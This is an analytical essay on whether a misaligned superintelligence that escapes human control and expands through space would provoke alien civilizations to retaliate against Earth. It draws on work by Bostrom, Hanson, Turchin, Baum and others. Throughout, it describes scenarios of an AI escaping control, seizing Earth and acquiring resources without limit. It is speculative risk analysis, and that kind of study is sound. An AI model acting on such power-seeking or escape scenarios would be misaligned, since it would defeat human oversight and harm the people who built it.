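# Would an expansionist AI built by humans provoke retaliation against Earth?

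## The argument and the assumptions it needs

Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about what a system that escapes human control would do to people on Earth. A smaller body of work, much of it by people who also think about extraterrestrial life, is about how anyone else in the universe would respond. In the basic case, engineers on Earth build an AI that escapes their control and launches probes toward nearby stars. Each probe takes apart the planets it finds, turns them into computers and more probes, and sends the new probes onward. After some thousands of years, machinery absorbs much of the light from a whole neighborhood of stars, which makes the region look odd from afar. An older civilization notices, works out that the change is spreading from a single point, and does not want its own stars to be next. It may try to stop the AI, and it may also take an interest in Earth,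 where the spread began.

The AI in this scenario is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field that matters. (Usage varies. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a forum essay on how such a system might treat its makers, uses the word only for AI that is better than humans at everything.) It is also misaligned, which means that its goals differ from those its makers intended or would endorse. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips and which would treat a planet as raw material. Finally, the AI is expansionist, which means that it spreads through space to take control of matter and energy. It is important to distinguish misalignment from expansion because either can occur without the other. A misaligned AI might want only to run undisturbed in one data center, while an aligned one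 might colonize the galaxy because its makers asked it to.

If the AI also holds on to what it takes, it becomes the start of what the economist Robin Hanson calls a grabby civilization. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) summarizes the model that Hanson and colleagues published in 2021, in which grabby aliens expand far and wide, clearly and visibly change the regions they colonize, and keep new life, and so new rivals, from arising there. The watchers are older civilizations or AIs, stronger than humanity, that can observe Earth or what comes out of it. They could well be AIs. The economist Wim Naudé argued in 2023 that any advanced alien civilization humanity meets is likely to be an AI, so a watcher may have a history similar to that of the AI it is watching.

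### From backstop to threat

On the largest scale, the usual worry about a misaligned AI is that it would take Earth, then the galaxy, then everything else within reach, and nothing would ever stop it. According to the backstop argument, a runaway AI threatens less of the universe than people fear, because stronger powers may already exist and would check it.

In an optimistic version, the check comes early enough to save humanity as well. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Alexey Turchin, 2018) surveys how aliens could contribute to human extinction. One of the few hopeful scenarios it covers is the "space zoo", in which aliens protect the region around Earth for ethical, scientific or recreational reasons. Turchin argues that this would raise humanity's chances of survival because the aliens would probably prevent some global catastrophes, though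 their help might be so foreign to human ethics as to be unacceptable.

A related argument also lowers the stakes, but without implying a threat to Earth. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out a "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis", on which spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one. If so, the universe would lose less if humanity failed, because other civilizations would use the galaxies anyway. This argument doesn't require any conflict, whereas the backstop argument needs a power both able and willing to halt a superintelligence by force.

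Such a power could also devastate the planet that released the superintelligence, though it might not want to. Anyone reassured by the backstop already assumes that watchers exist, that they would object to the AI, and that they would act, leaving open only what they would act against. Turchin argues that alien machines hiding in the solar system would have to prevent humanity from creating a self-improving AI in order to protect themselves. That would also protect the rest of the galaxy, but the consequences for humanity would depend entirely on how the machines did it.

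James_Miller and avturchin come closest to stating the reverse argument outright in their November 2025 forum proposal, *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. They write that aliens already observing Earth are unlikely to let humanity build a machine that could consume the galaxy, and might stop humanity peacefully or by annihilating it. Stated in full, the argument needs six premises.

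1. Watchers exist within reach of Earth, or of what comes out of it.
2. They object to an AI that expands through space.
3. They would respond to it with force.
4. They could make that response succeed.
5. The harm would fall on the civilization of origin (humanity, with its descendants and successors), and not only on the AI.
6. A misaligned AI is likelier than an aligned one to bring this about.

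The conclusion is that building a misaligned AI carries an added prudential cost, over and above whatever the AI does to its makers directly.

"Prudential" here means based on one's own interests. Turchin makes a related moral argument, under the name "a-risk", that humans might cause the extinction of aliens or prevent them from ever appearing, which would be very bad on a sufficiently impartial ethics. Someone who does not care about aliens can dismiss that argument, but if the six premises are true, they give even that person a reason for concern, because humanity would be harmed. In *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, by contrast, the AI has to fear retaliation for mistreating the humans who built it.

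Aliens could object to an expansionist AI without using force against it, and could use force against it without harming Earth. *UFOs*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, tells a story, which he does not claim as fact, about aliens who already live close by. Their planet formed in the same stellar nursery as the Sun, and the same drifting rocks seeded both worlds with life. Their government forbids mass aggressive expansion and taking planets and stars apart, and they would like humanity to follow the same rule. But they are reluctant to kill, crush or enslave anyone to enforce it, since otherwise, Hanson points out, they would have done so by now. Instead, they let people glimpse their impressive machines, hoping that humans will admire and copy them. They could presumably win any fight, but they do not want one. Hanson leaves open what they would do if humans did not copy them and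 the probes went out anyway.

The fifth premise, that the harm lands on Earth, also assumes that humans are still alive when anyone responds and that the responder has a reason to attack Earth. A misaligned AI may have killed its makers by then. Or it may have left them behind, and a watcher who wants to halt the expansion front, the moving outer edge of the region the AI controls, might gain nothing by attacking the place where the AI started.

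The premise about misalignment does a different job from the other five, which by themselves give a reason to worry about expansion, whoever is directing it. Turchin names a wave of AI expanding from Earth as one of the main ways in which humanity could affect every other civilization, and he says that this holds whether the AI is friendly or not. Suppose the watchers agree with him. Then a perfectly obedient AI that settles the galaxy on humanity's behalf runs the same risk as a paperclip maximizer, and what the argument supports is staying home. To get a reason for alignment out of it, one needs an inequality:

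P(harm to Earth from watchers | misaligned AI) > P(harm to Earth from watchers | aligned AI)

If the two sides are equal, the argument says nothing about alignment, however large both of them are.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft in outline form, provides the best-developed philosophical background for the idea that watchers would object. It uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or gods.

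Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host. He relies on the chance that our world is a simulation, the chance that the universe is infinite or at least immensely large, theories that posit many universes, and some religious views. But he calls it very far from certain, and "arguably not even likely", that the observable universe contains other civilizations. So one can accept everything he says about whether the host exists and still doubt the first premise in its ordinary physical sense. A civilization so remote that its light will never reach us can belong to the host, but it cannot send a fleet here.

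Host members might have cosmic norms, rules of conduct that they expect one another and newcomers to follow. Bostrom compares these to the rules of a social club and to the Geneva Convention. He suggests several ways very different beings could come to share such norms. Their values might converge as they mature. Those that meet might work out rules as human societies do, and those that never meet might still predict one another's choices and adjust their own accordingly. He also allows that the host might be disorganized, with members working against one another, though even enemies can want an arbitrator strong enough to end their fight.

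Bostrom gives both moral and prudential reasons for humans to care about the norms. To illustrate the moral reasons, he imagines a traveler sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who have all asked to keep the window open. The traveler has some reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to shut it. Bostrom spends one sentence on the prudential reason, which humans have insofar as the consequences for themselves or their interests might depend, directly or indirectly, on how well their actions conform to the norms. He does not say what those consequences would be.

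He concludes that humans should try to make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates, respects the host's norms and does not push its own aims too hard. It might be free to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. He writes that the host may not want an antagonistic or quarrelsome superintelligence.

Bostrom does not predict an attack on Earth. The closest his draft comes to describing a specific loss is a missed opportunity, since a cooperative superintelligence could be a valuable trading partner for the others and a quarrelsome one presumably could not. Some of his claims even suggest less reason for fear. He thinks the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make it much more likely that humanity never will. Anyone who reads the draft as a warning about retaliation has to add the assumptions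 that the response would involve force and that it would harm Earth.

The draft offers a reason to think that norms against reckless expansion could exist, plus a conditional version of the claim about misalignment. Some goals are resource-satiable, almost fully met with modest resources, while others are resource-hungry and always gain from more. Bostrom says the host might prefer that humans solve alignment, but he makes this conditional on a big assumption, that alignment failures are more likely to produce AIs with resource-hungry goals.

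### Four kinds of watcher

The plausibility of the rest of the argument depends heavily on where the watchers are. Turchin sorts the dangers from aliens largely by location, and four of his locations matter here: inside the solar system, nearby, very far away, and beyond physical reach.

Resident watchers would already be in the solar system, most likely as small machines. William Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, gives the most detailed account of why they might be here. His larger aim is to defend the hypothesis that aliens are active on Earth today, which few academics will consider, but his reasoning about motives can be judged separately. Lane argues that any civilization will want to survive and gather information, whatever its ultimate goals. An early civilization could do both by sending out self-copying probes, which at one percent of the speed of light would travel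 from the galactic center to the edge in about five million years. The probes would find inhabited planets, hide there and study them. They would also stand ready to "terminate" potential rivals before these became dangerous, which means removing the threat by any means, not necessarily extinction. Because a living civilization keeps producing new information, the watchers can delay termination for as long as they remain able to do it quickly. Lane thinks that AI would greatly increase the danger they perceive, because it speeds up the development of all other technologies.

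In Turchin's blunter version, machines wait until humanity crosses some unknown threshold and then attack. In that case, humanity's survival shows only that it has not crossed the threshold yet. Vinding's silent rulers, another variant, spread widely without leaving visible marks, let life develop inside their territory, and prevent any young civilization from growing into a rival. If watchers like these exist, the AI in the opening story probably never converts its first star, because they would know about it while it was still on Earth, with people living near it.

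Nearby watchers live within a few hundred light-years. They can study Earth's atmosphere and pick up its radio signals, but only after a long wait. Lane imagines a civilization 100 light-years away that first learns of humanity from the signals leaving Earth today. It would see a species with a history of violence, weapons in space and AI under development, and might well decide that this was already a threat. Turchin doubts that such neighbors exist, because the timing would have to be so exact. A civilization at that distance whose ships travel at a tenth of light speed could reach Earth in 1,000 years, so if it has not yet arrived, it must have acquired star travel within the past 1,000 years. The ages of civilizations in the galaxy could differ by 5 billion years, and dividing 1,000 by 5 billion gives odds of one in 5 million.

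For the same reason, Turchin expects that any advanced civilization that has not reached Earth started very far away, perhaps tens or hundreds of millions of light-years. Observers that distant cannot see present-day Earth. If they ever learn of humanity, it will probably be through the AI, and they will know Earth as the center of an expanding sphere. Grabby civilizations that have not yet met another civilization would be among these observers.

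No ship from Earth could ever reach the remaining watchers. For simulators, this barrier is one-sided. If humans live in a simulation, nothing in it can affect the people running it, but they can presumably change anything in it. Turchin mentions that they might switch it off once they had learned what they wanted. Bostrom notes that they may have reasons not to interfere, for instance if the simulation is only useful when left alone.

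The other parties beyond reach cannot physically affect humanity or be affected by it. They and humans could only reason about each other, which Turchin discusses under the name "acausal deals". In the mechanism Bostrom describes, a distant party controls a region, and humans (or their AI) care what happens there. The party models how humans behave and treats its region better or worse according to what the model predicts. Humans who realize this have a reason to behave well, even though no signal passes between the two. The party's only "force" is its ability to make things go badly, in its own territory, for something that people on Earth value. It cannot hurt anyone on Earth, and it has no leverage over people who value nothing in its territory.

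A civilization can move from one of these categories to another. Bostrom points out that people beyond the host's direct reach may come within it once they create a superintelligence that joins the host. An expanding AI could have the same effect more crudely, by carrying evidence of Earth to places where it would otherwise have arrived much later or not at all.

The first premise, that there are any watchers within reach, is seriously disputed. Lane acknowledges that searches for alien signals and engineering have confirmed nothing so far, and the reviewer in Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) infers from the absence of visitors that humanity is probably the first technological civilization in its galaxy. This report assumes the premise from here on, because the other five can fail even if it is true.

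## Who would object to expansion, and why

The second premise, that watchers would object to an AI spreading through space, is a guess about the motives of beings nobody has met. Almost any agent with plans, whatever its tastes, needs matter and energy to carry them out and would rather keep what it has. Self-defense is therefore the least speculative reason to object to an AI that turns whole planets into machinery.

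### Self-defense

The main discussion of this motive grew out of a dispute about whether aliens exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that they do not. He reasoned that any advanced civilization would explore with self-replicating probes, because it would have to pay only for the first few. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that such probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is far older than that, and nobody has found a probe.

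Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in a 1983 reply, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", that if probes multiplied exponentially, the copies of a single one could use up the entire mass of the galaxy within 2 million years, a figure that *Cosmological thinking* (2010) repeats. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they thought such machines would endanger their makers as well as every species they met, and that any civilization able to build them would realize this was suicidal. The encyclopedia article *Self-replicating spacecraft* says they also reasoned that an intelligent species would try to destroy anyone else's probes as soon as it detected them.

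The claim that every civilization would decline to build probes is more doubtful than the claim that cautious civilizations would want to stop the others. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calls Sagan's explanation weak and points out that humans are already working on self-replicating machines despite the danger. Ellery's own group has 3D-printed electric motors of a kind that might one day be made from asteroid material. If humans are doing this, other species presumably would too, which would give the civilizations that hold back more to fear.

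Tipler had already answered part of this worry. Wiley recounts that Tipler conceded in a 1980 paper that a probe might mutate and start breeding without limit, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could build in restrictions that stop any faulty copy from working. Wiley supports this by comparing the risk to cancer. A mission to every star in the galaxy involves about 100 billion acts of copying. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of runaway probes would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

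This is a reasonable answer to a worry about accidents, but it doesn't help against a misaligned AI. A paperclip maximizer needs no mutation to become harmful, and careful copying only ensures that every probe it sends out shares its goal. Wiley thinks that Sagan's side pictures a reckless civilization slightly ahead of humanity, while Tipler's side pictures a brilliant probe that a far more advanced civilization has built for benevolent exploration. A misaligned superintelligence would be a brilliant machine with reckless makers. Wiley expects a probe that intelligent to notice if one of its offspring were "severely and harmfully abnormal". But the probe would judge abnormality by its own goals, and might see nothing wrong with an offspring that consumed planets.

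Sagan and Newman's assumed replication rate, which was much higher than Tipler's, is more open to doubt. Robert Freitas, who published the first concept for a self-replicating probe, thought that both sides had assumed unrealistically capable machines, and that more modest ones would probably have no visible effect on the galaxy. An AI that grew slowly and used only unclaimed systems would frighten fewer observers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts this kind of growth, on the grounds that any strategic AI would treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk. If that is right, AI observers would share Sagan and Newman's fear, but the AI from Earth might give them little cause for it.

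According to Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilizations might have built machines to prey on probes. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) models a version in which the hunters are mutated probes, and tracks births, deaths and movements star by star. In Kipping's summary, the hunters generally do not meaningfully reduce the number of probes. Wiley had explained why one might expect this. The probes travel outward in every direction at full speed and stop only to copy themselves, and self-replicating hunters have to stop for the same reason. A civilization that understood this would still want the probes gone, but would strongly prefer to stop them before they left home.

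### Rivals and protectors

Some civilizations might object because they want the same stars for themselves. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, call a civilization selfish if it places intrinsic value only on its own lives, welfare and so on. They describe a "maximally expansive" one that grows as fast as it sustainably can, and that would probably consume Earth's resources and destroy humanity if humans got in the way. Such a civilization would certainly object to a competitor, but it would come for Earth's resources whether or not humans had built anything dangerous. Among selfish civilizations, only those that would otherwise have left Earth alone add to the risk of building the AI.

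A universalist civilization, in the same scheme, gives equal weight to whatever it values wherever that occurs. If it values happiness, human happiness counts as much as its own. Baum and colleagues explain why such a civilization might still harm humanity. Suppose it values civilizations themselves, and wants there to be as many of them, or as wide a variety, as possible. Other things being equal, it would want humanity to survive. But it may have noticed that fast expanders tend to destroy other civilizations, much as humans have destroyed many species on Earth. It would prefer that humanity change its ways, but if it doubted that humanity could, it might destroy humanity to protect other civilizations. It would have reason to do so early, because a civilization may become harder to destroy as it spreads.

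Baum and colleagues think extraterrestrials may just now be starting to be able to detect humanity's expansion, because greenhouse gas emissions change the atmosphere's composition and therefore the light that reaches a distant telescope. They recommend that humans avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. They mention people who argue that Earth's ecosystems would be better off without humans as a human precedent for harmful impartiality. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, since holding that view is very different from acting on it.

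Their case also depends on the watchers having no gentler option. A universalist has to count humanity's destruction as a loss, and a civilization strong enough to destroy humanity could probably warn it first, or disable the AI and leave humans alive. It would also be acting on poor evidence. Carbon dioxide in an atmosphere is evidence that someone burns fuel, but it is very weak evidence about the goals of a machine built there. Baum and colleagues give reasons to expect restraint. Uncooperative civilizations may tend to die out early, and those that survive by living sustainably may not need anyone else's planet. They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, and say that the likelihood of this one is difficult to estimate.

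A universalist would reason differently if the AI were misaligned. If the watchers expected it to kill its makers, holding back would not save humanity and would put other civilizations at risk. The same paper lists the reverse case among unintentional harms: an otherwise benevolent alien civilization loses control of an AI, which then probably destroys humanity while pursuing some goal of its own. Few people would deny that humans in that position had grounds to object.

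### Keepers of order

Other watchers might object because the AI would upset an arrangement they had made among themselves. Vinding's silent rulers, who expand quietly and put down rivals, are the most developed example. Vinding suggests that a power might stay quiet to study young civilizations, or to hide from others whose intentions it cannot judge. Keeping its settlements small and spread out could also protect it from internal conflict. Or the old powers may have realized that quiet expansion keeps the peace among them. Vinding compares this to how states refrain from seizing international waters, partly because they know that a larger coalition would try to undo any seizure.

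An AI that dismantled planets in the middle of such an arrangement would be hard to ignore. It would take stars that others had left alone, and a civilization in hiding would also object that it was drawing attention to the region. The astrophysicist Steven Soter proposed a similar idea in 2005, the quarantine hypothesis, in which established civilizations contain any newcomer bent on unlimited expansion.

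Hanson's nearby aliens go further, because their government applies its rule against mass expansion to its own people. Hanson has suggested that such governments might also ban advanced AI. A rule like this lasts only as long as someone can enforce it, and settlers many light-years away may stop obeying. A machine much more intelligent than the officials in charge of it may also stop obeying, so a government that feared the settlers would probably fear the machine too.

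All of these schemes face a problem of scale. Kipping mentions it when discussing the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens deliberately leave Earth undisturbed. This would require a dominant culture spanning the galaxy, which seems contrived given the distances and the speed of light. A single dissenting faction could leave and start claiming stars. Vinding answers that advanced civilizations may be very good at keeping themselves stable, and that a much larger loyal majority could chase down a few defectors. Civilizations of separate origin wouldn't have to agree either. If the first to expand in some region happened to be a quiet one, it could impose its rule on everyone who arose there later, perhaps across a billion light-years or more. This argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the stability lasting as long as the territory does.

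Kipping's calculation shows that a regime that polices expansion could miss very few launches. It treats expansion as an infection that starts at random in some galaxy, spreads at a fixed speed, and leaves the regions it crosses without observers like humans. If probes move at a tenth of light speed and the first launches were possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to light speed, one per billion galaxies would be enough. So anyone who thinks watchers are common has to explain why no infection has reached Earth. Policing would explain it, but so would a widespread lack of interest in expanding, in which case the AI would have far fewer enemies.

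### Shared physical danger

A watcher with no use for other stars, no feelings about other civilizations and no rule to defend might still worry that a powerful newcomer could set off a disaster. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) lists dangers that might destroy a galactic civilization, including self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and change the physics of everything it reached. JordanStone argues that without extremely widespread and effective governance, someone will almost inevitably cause such a disaster, because every independent actor adds another chance of one.

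The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let each of N independent powers have a probability p per century of ruining the galaxy. The galaxy's chance of getting through T centuries is

(1 − p)^(NT) ≈ e^(−pNT)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 billion settled star systems, each run independently, and p is one in a trillion. The galaxy then has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. Making each power ten times safer only makes the galaxy last ten times as long on average.

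An older civilization that believed a single actor could ruin the universe for everybody would want the other powers to be fewer or weaker. It might cap each one's resources below the level needed to cause a catastrophe, and keep enough force to break up any that exceeded the cap. An AI that converted star after star would exceed it quickly. Even a distant civilization that wanted nothing the AI would take would therefore have a motive to stop it.

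Much of this depends on unsettled physics. A reader commenting on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that most galaxy-scale disasters either are ones civilizations could defend themselves against, such as self-replicating probes, or require shaky assumptions about physics. A cap would also do little against dangers that take few resources to create, and it would leave the enforcer as the only power able to create those that take many. The formula also treats each actor's chance of causing a disaster, p, as fixed and independent. If advanced civilizations mostly agree that nobody should run experiments that could destroy the galaxy, p might be so small that even 100 billion of them could coexist.

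### Watchers who would not object

Many civilizations watching the expansion might not care. Baum and colleagues describe civilizations that are content with their own planet, absorbed in spiritual practices, or willing to send out only a few passive probes. They offer these as reasons why aliens might never get in touch, but such civilizations would also be reluctant to police anyone else's expansion. Even a civilization that wants nothing from other stars would object to an expansion front heading for its own, though it might not object if the AI went around.

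Ellery reports the astronomer Michael Hart's objection that explanations based on alien attitudes cannot apply to all civilizations at all times. Kipping cites other astronomers who call the mistake of assuming they can the "monocultural fallacy". Hart's objection counts equally against the claims that every advanced civilization would object to an expansionist AI and that none would. The second premise requires only one objector within reach, so variety among civilizations makes it more likely to be true. Variety also makes it more likely that some civilizations would side with the AI, or at least hinder an attack.

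Selection might have reduced the number of objectors, however. Suppose a civilization expands faster when it devotes more of its resources to spreading. A quiet power uses some of its resources to stay quiet. It may also have to forgo most of its stars' energy, because a swarm of collectors large enough to capture a star's output would be visible from far away. Louder powers would then expand faster and end up with most of the territory, and few of the surviving watchers would object to expansion on principle.

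Vinding replied to this objection that loudness has disadvantages too. Giant structures take resources to build, and the energy they collect then has to catch up with scouts who may already be travelling at close to top speed. An army racing to occupy empty territory would probably send nimble scouts ahead before it built anything massive. Vinding also thinks it quite plausible that advanced civilizations could reach the maximum possible speed whether they were loud or quiet, in which case being loud would gain them nothing. Nobody knows enough about the engineering to settle this. If the loud civilizations do win, the selection argument rules out observers who would object to expansion on principle, but a grabby civilization would still object to an AI from Earth competing for the same stars.

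In 2011 the physicist Adrian Kent suggested that selection works in the opposite direction. He proposed that evolution on a cosmic scale tends to extinguish species that conspicuously advertise themselves, leaving discreet ones. On this view, an expander could be attacked even if nobody objected to expansion, because something might destroy whatever it notices, and few things would be more noticeable than an expansion front. Whether Kent or the critics of quiet expansion are right depends largely on whether an expander can grow faster than its enemies can find and destroy it.

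### Does it matter that the expander is an AI?

For most of these motives, it matters very little whether humans or an AI lead the expansion. Someone defending their home star, or somebody else's, cares whether the newcomers will take it, and human settlers with obedient machines could take it as thoroughly as a runaway AI. A grabby rival would feel the same about either. Baum and colleagues were writing about humanity's own expansion, and their case for an early strike does not depend on AI. A superintelligence might, however, make the objection more urgent by expanding faster.

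The keepers of order are the exception, because they might object even to an AI that never expanded. Vinding's rulers act against anyone who approaches their own level of power, and a superintelligence might approach it before launching any probes. An AI that stayed in one data center would be no threat to a farmer on another star, but it could still alarm these rulers. A government that had banned advanced AI, as Hanson imagines, would presumably object to the machine's existence, wherever it was and whatever it did.

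A civilization that feared a shared physical catastrophe might even prefer the AI to human settlers. The danger grows with the number of independent decision-makers. An AI whose copies all reason alike would be close to a single decision-maker, however many stars it held, whereas human colonies that drifted apart over thousands of years would be many. But if the AI ever decided that a dangerous experiment was worth the risk, it might run the experiment everywhere.

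None of the observers in this list needs to know whether the AI is misaligned to object to it. Bostrom suggests that alignment failures may be more likely to produce resource-hungry goals, so aligned and misaligned AIs could differ in this respect. But an aligned AI ordered to settle the whole galaxy would offend nearly every objector described here.

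## Whether misalignment itself would give offence

Watchers have no obvious reason to care whether an AI's goals match what its makers intended. They might care a great deal about how much the AI takes and whether it respects what belongs to others. A misaligned AI could expand without breaking the watchers' rules, and an aligned one could break them on its makers' orders. Misalignment therefore adds to the danger of retaliation only if misaligned AIs are more likely to behave in ways that watchers dislike.

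In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith distinguishes having strange goals from treating others badly. He imagines a sect of kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding people who spend their own money on filling their garages with paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, their neighbors have no grounds for complaint. If the sect grew rich honestly and turned most of the unclaimed universe into paperclips, Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking their things. A watcher could likewise object to an AI that invades but tolerate one that merely has strange goals.

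### Four AIs

A misaligned AI might want very little. Developers trying to build an AI scientist could instead get an AI that cares only about keeping its own reward counter at the maximum, which takes one computer and a power supply. It could still be deadly to people. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which proposes giving AIs the harmless things they want, concedes that such AIs would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. But an AI that seizes Earth to protect one computer has taken nothing from anyone beyond Earth, and few watchers would mind except those who object to any superintelligence.

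AIs like this may be rare. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI with one satiable preference and one insatiable preference is insatiable overall. Suppose an AI values resources x at s(x) + cx, where s levels off early and c is tiny. One power plant might bring s close to its maximum, but each further unit of resources still adds at least c, so the AI has a reason to keep acquiring more.

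An AI with no open-ended goal might also expand to protect the little it has. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek power and resources to achieve those goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defenses of this idea and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AIs would disempower humanity. Predicting that an AI would fill the galaxy to protect one computer seems to require a version at least as strong.

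A misaligned AI that wants unlimited resources, like the paperclip maximizer, would trouble almost any watcher within its reach, because it has a use for every planet and gives no weight to who lives there. It might respect a border while it expected to lose a war, but it would have a reason to cross that border as soon as it expected to win.

Now suppose the AI is loyal to humans, who have told it to claim every reachable galaxy. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, on the assumption that nobody else is using them. To a watcher defending its home, this AI is as unwelcome as the paperclip maximizer. A universalist watcher that valued happiness might mind less, since it would presumably prefer a galaxy of flourishing people to one of paperclips.

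The loyal AI might also treat the aliens it meets better than a misaligned one would. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that in a sufficiently rich society even very weak concerns can be satisfied. Their example is a planner who cares mostly about consumers and only slightly about animals. While the society is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap, but at some level of wealth the planner discourages it. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never do so. The same reasoning should apply to aliens. Humanity would lose almost nothing by leaving a few inhabited galaxies alone, so even a slight concern for aliens could be enough to make humans do it, whereas a paperclip maximizer has no such concern. This is probably the best reason to expect an aligned expander to cause less offence than a misaligned one.

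Human concern for others can also be a reason to interfere with them. Carlsmith notes that many theories of what makes the world good apply to the whole world, including what other people do in their own territory. He mentions *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children and decide to intervene by force. An AI sent out to end suffering everywhere would have a motive to enter other civilizations' territory, while an AI built like Carlsmith's sect would not.

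The fourth AI is loyal to humans and stays within limits, such as the solar system and a few empty stars nearby. Hardly anyone would object to what it took, but some watchers might object to its existence, and others might doubt that the limits would last. A perfectly obedient AI stays within them only as long as humans want it to, and their descendants may want something else. A misaligned AI with a small, permanent goal might therefore be more predictable.

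### The argument in Bostrom's appendix

An appendix to Bostrom's draft gives the most careful treatment of what a cosmic host would want from a new AI. He expects superintelligences to recognize whatever reasons there are for respecting cosmic norms. If those reasons are prudential, even a misaligned superintelligence can be expected to comply, but if they are moral, compliance may depend on the AI having moral motives of its own. So misalignment makes no difference to whether an AI keeps norms that are in everyone's interest, except perhaps where it expects to get away with breaking them.

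Bostrom then considers an argument that the host should not mind what goals humans give their AI. Suppose the host consists of superintelligences built by humanlike civilizations, so numerous and varied that any goal humans might instill is already held by some of them. Humanity's AI would be one more draw from the same distribution, which looks fair to the existing members. Bostrom thinks this argument is very shaky, because the host may include beings with other origins, such as gods, and its norms may give more weight to members with more power.

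The argument also assumes that no goal refers to its holder. Wanting there to be more paperclips fits this assumption, since the same paperclip can please two AIs that both want more. But if an existing AI and a newcomer each have the goal "I get high reward", their goals are the same word for word, yet the newcomer's success does nothing for the existing AI. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. The existing AIs would rather have a newcomer that wanted *them* to get high reward, so even a host full of reward-seekers might not want another one.

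Bostrom thinks the host plausibly cares less about what a new AI's goals are than about how cooperative the AI is. He says this might depend partly on the AI's decision theory, meaning the rules by which it turns beliefs and goals into choices, and partly on how easily limited resources can satisfy its goals. An AI whose goals are nearly met with one galaxy loses little by giving up the rest, unlike an AI that values every additional star.

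Human values, he says, look quite satiable. We would much rather be certain of having one galaxy for our goals than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred. If u(n) is the value of having n galaxies and u(0) is zero, this preference means that

u(1) > 0.01 × u(100)

and so a hundred galaxies are worth less than a hundred times as much as one. If value were proportional to the number of galaxies, the two options would be exactly equal. This is why he thinks the host might prefer that humans solve alignment, provided that failures do tend to be resource-hungry.

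However, if failed alignment generally leads to the same goal, and most host members are themselves products of such failures, they may well welcome another misaligned AI, even a resource-hungry one, because it would share their goal. An aligned AI would be the one with a different goal. Bostrom writes that, for all anyone knows, almost all alignment failures across civilizations might point in the same direction. But if failures have a reasonable chance of producing several competing resource-hungry goals, each new misaligned AI may be a rival to most of the existing members, and the host may again prefer alignment.

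A misaligned newcomer would be welcome only if its goal matched the host's very closely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could share the universe, explains why a near match might not be enough. Two people who worship different gods have less to gain from a deal with each other than either has from a deal with an environmentalist, because no single act serves both gods. Two AIs that want to fill space with computers, but disagree about what the computers should run, would have the same problem. The goal would also have to be non-indexical, meaning that it doesn't refer to the AI that holds it. Nobody has evidence about what alignment failures elsewhere produce, but these requirements are so strict that rivalry seems more likely than a welcome.

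The main text of Bostrom's draft says it is unclear how alignment affects an AI's agreeableness to the host. It also suggests that giving an AI a highly resource-satiable goal could be technically easier than fully aligning it with what humans want. For reasons unrelated to aliens, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) similarly proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, as an extra defense in case alignment fails. If this worked, misaligned AIs would less often be resource-hungry, which would weaken Bostrom's reason for the host to prefer alignment.

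### How satiable are human values?

Preferring one certain galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred shows that an agent values each extra galaxy less, but not that it would ever stop wanting more. Suppose an agent values n galaxies at the square root of n. It rates the certain galaxy at 1 and the gamble at 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, so it chooses the certain galaxy by a wide margin, as humans do. But humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, according to *No easy eutopia*, a companion to *Convergence and Compromise*, and the agent would value all of them about 141,000 times as much as one. It would take them all if nobody stopped it.

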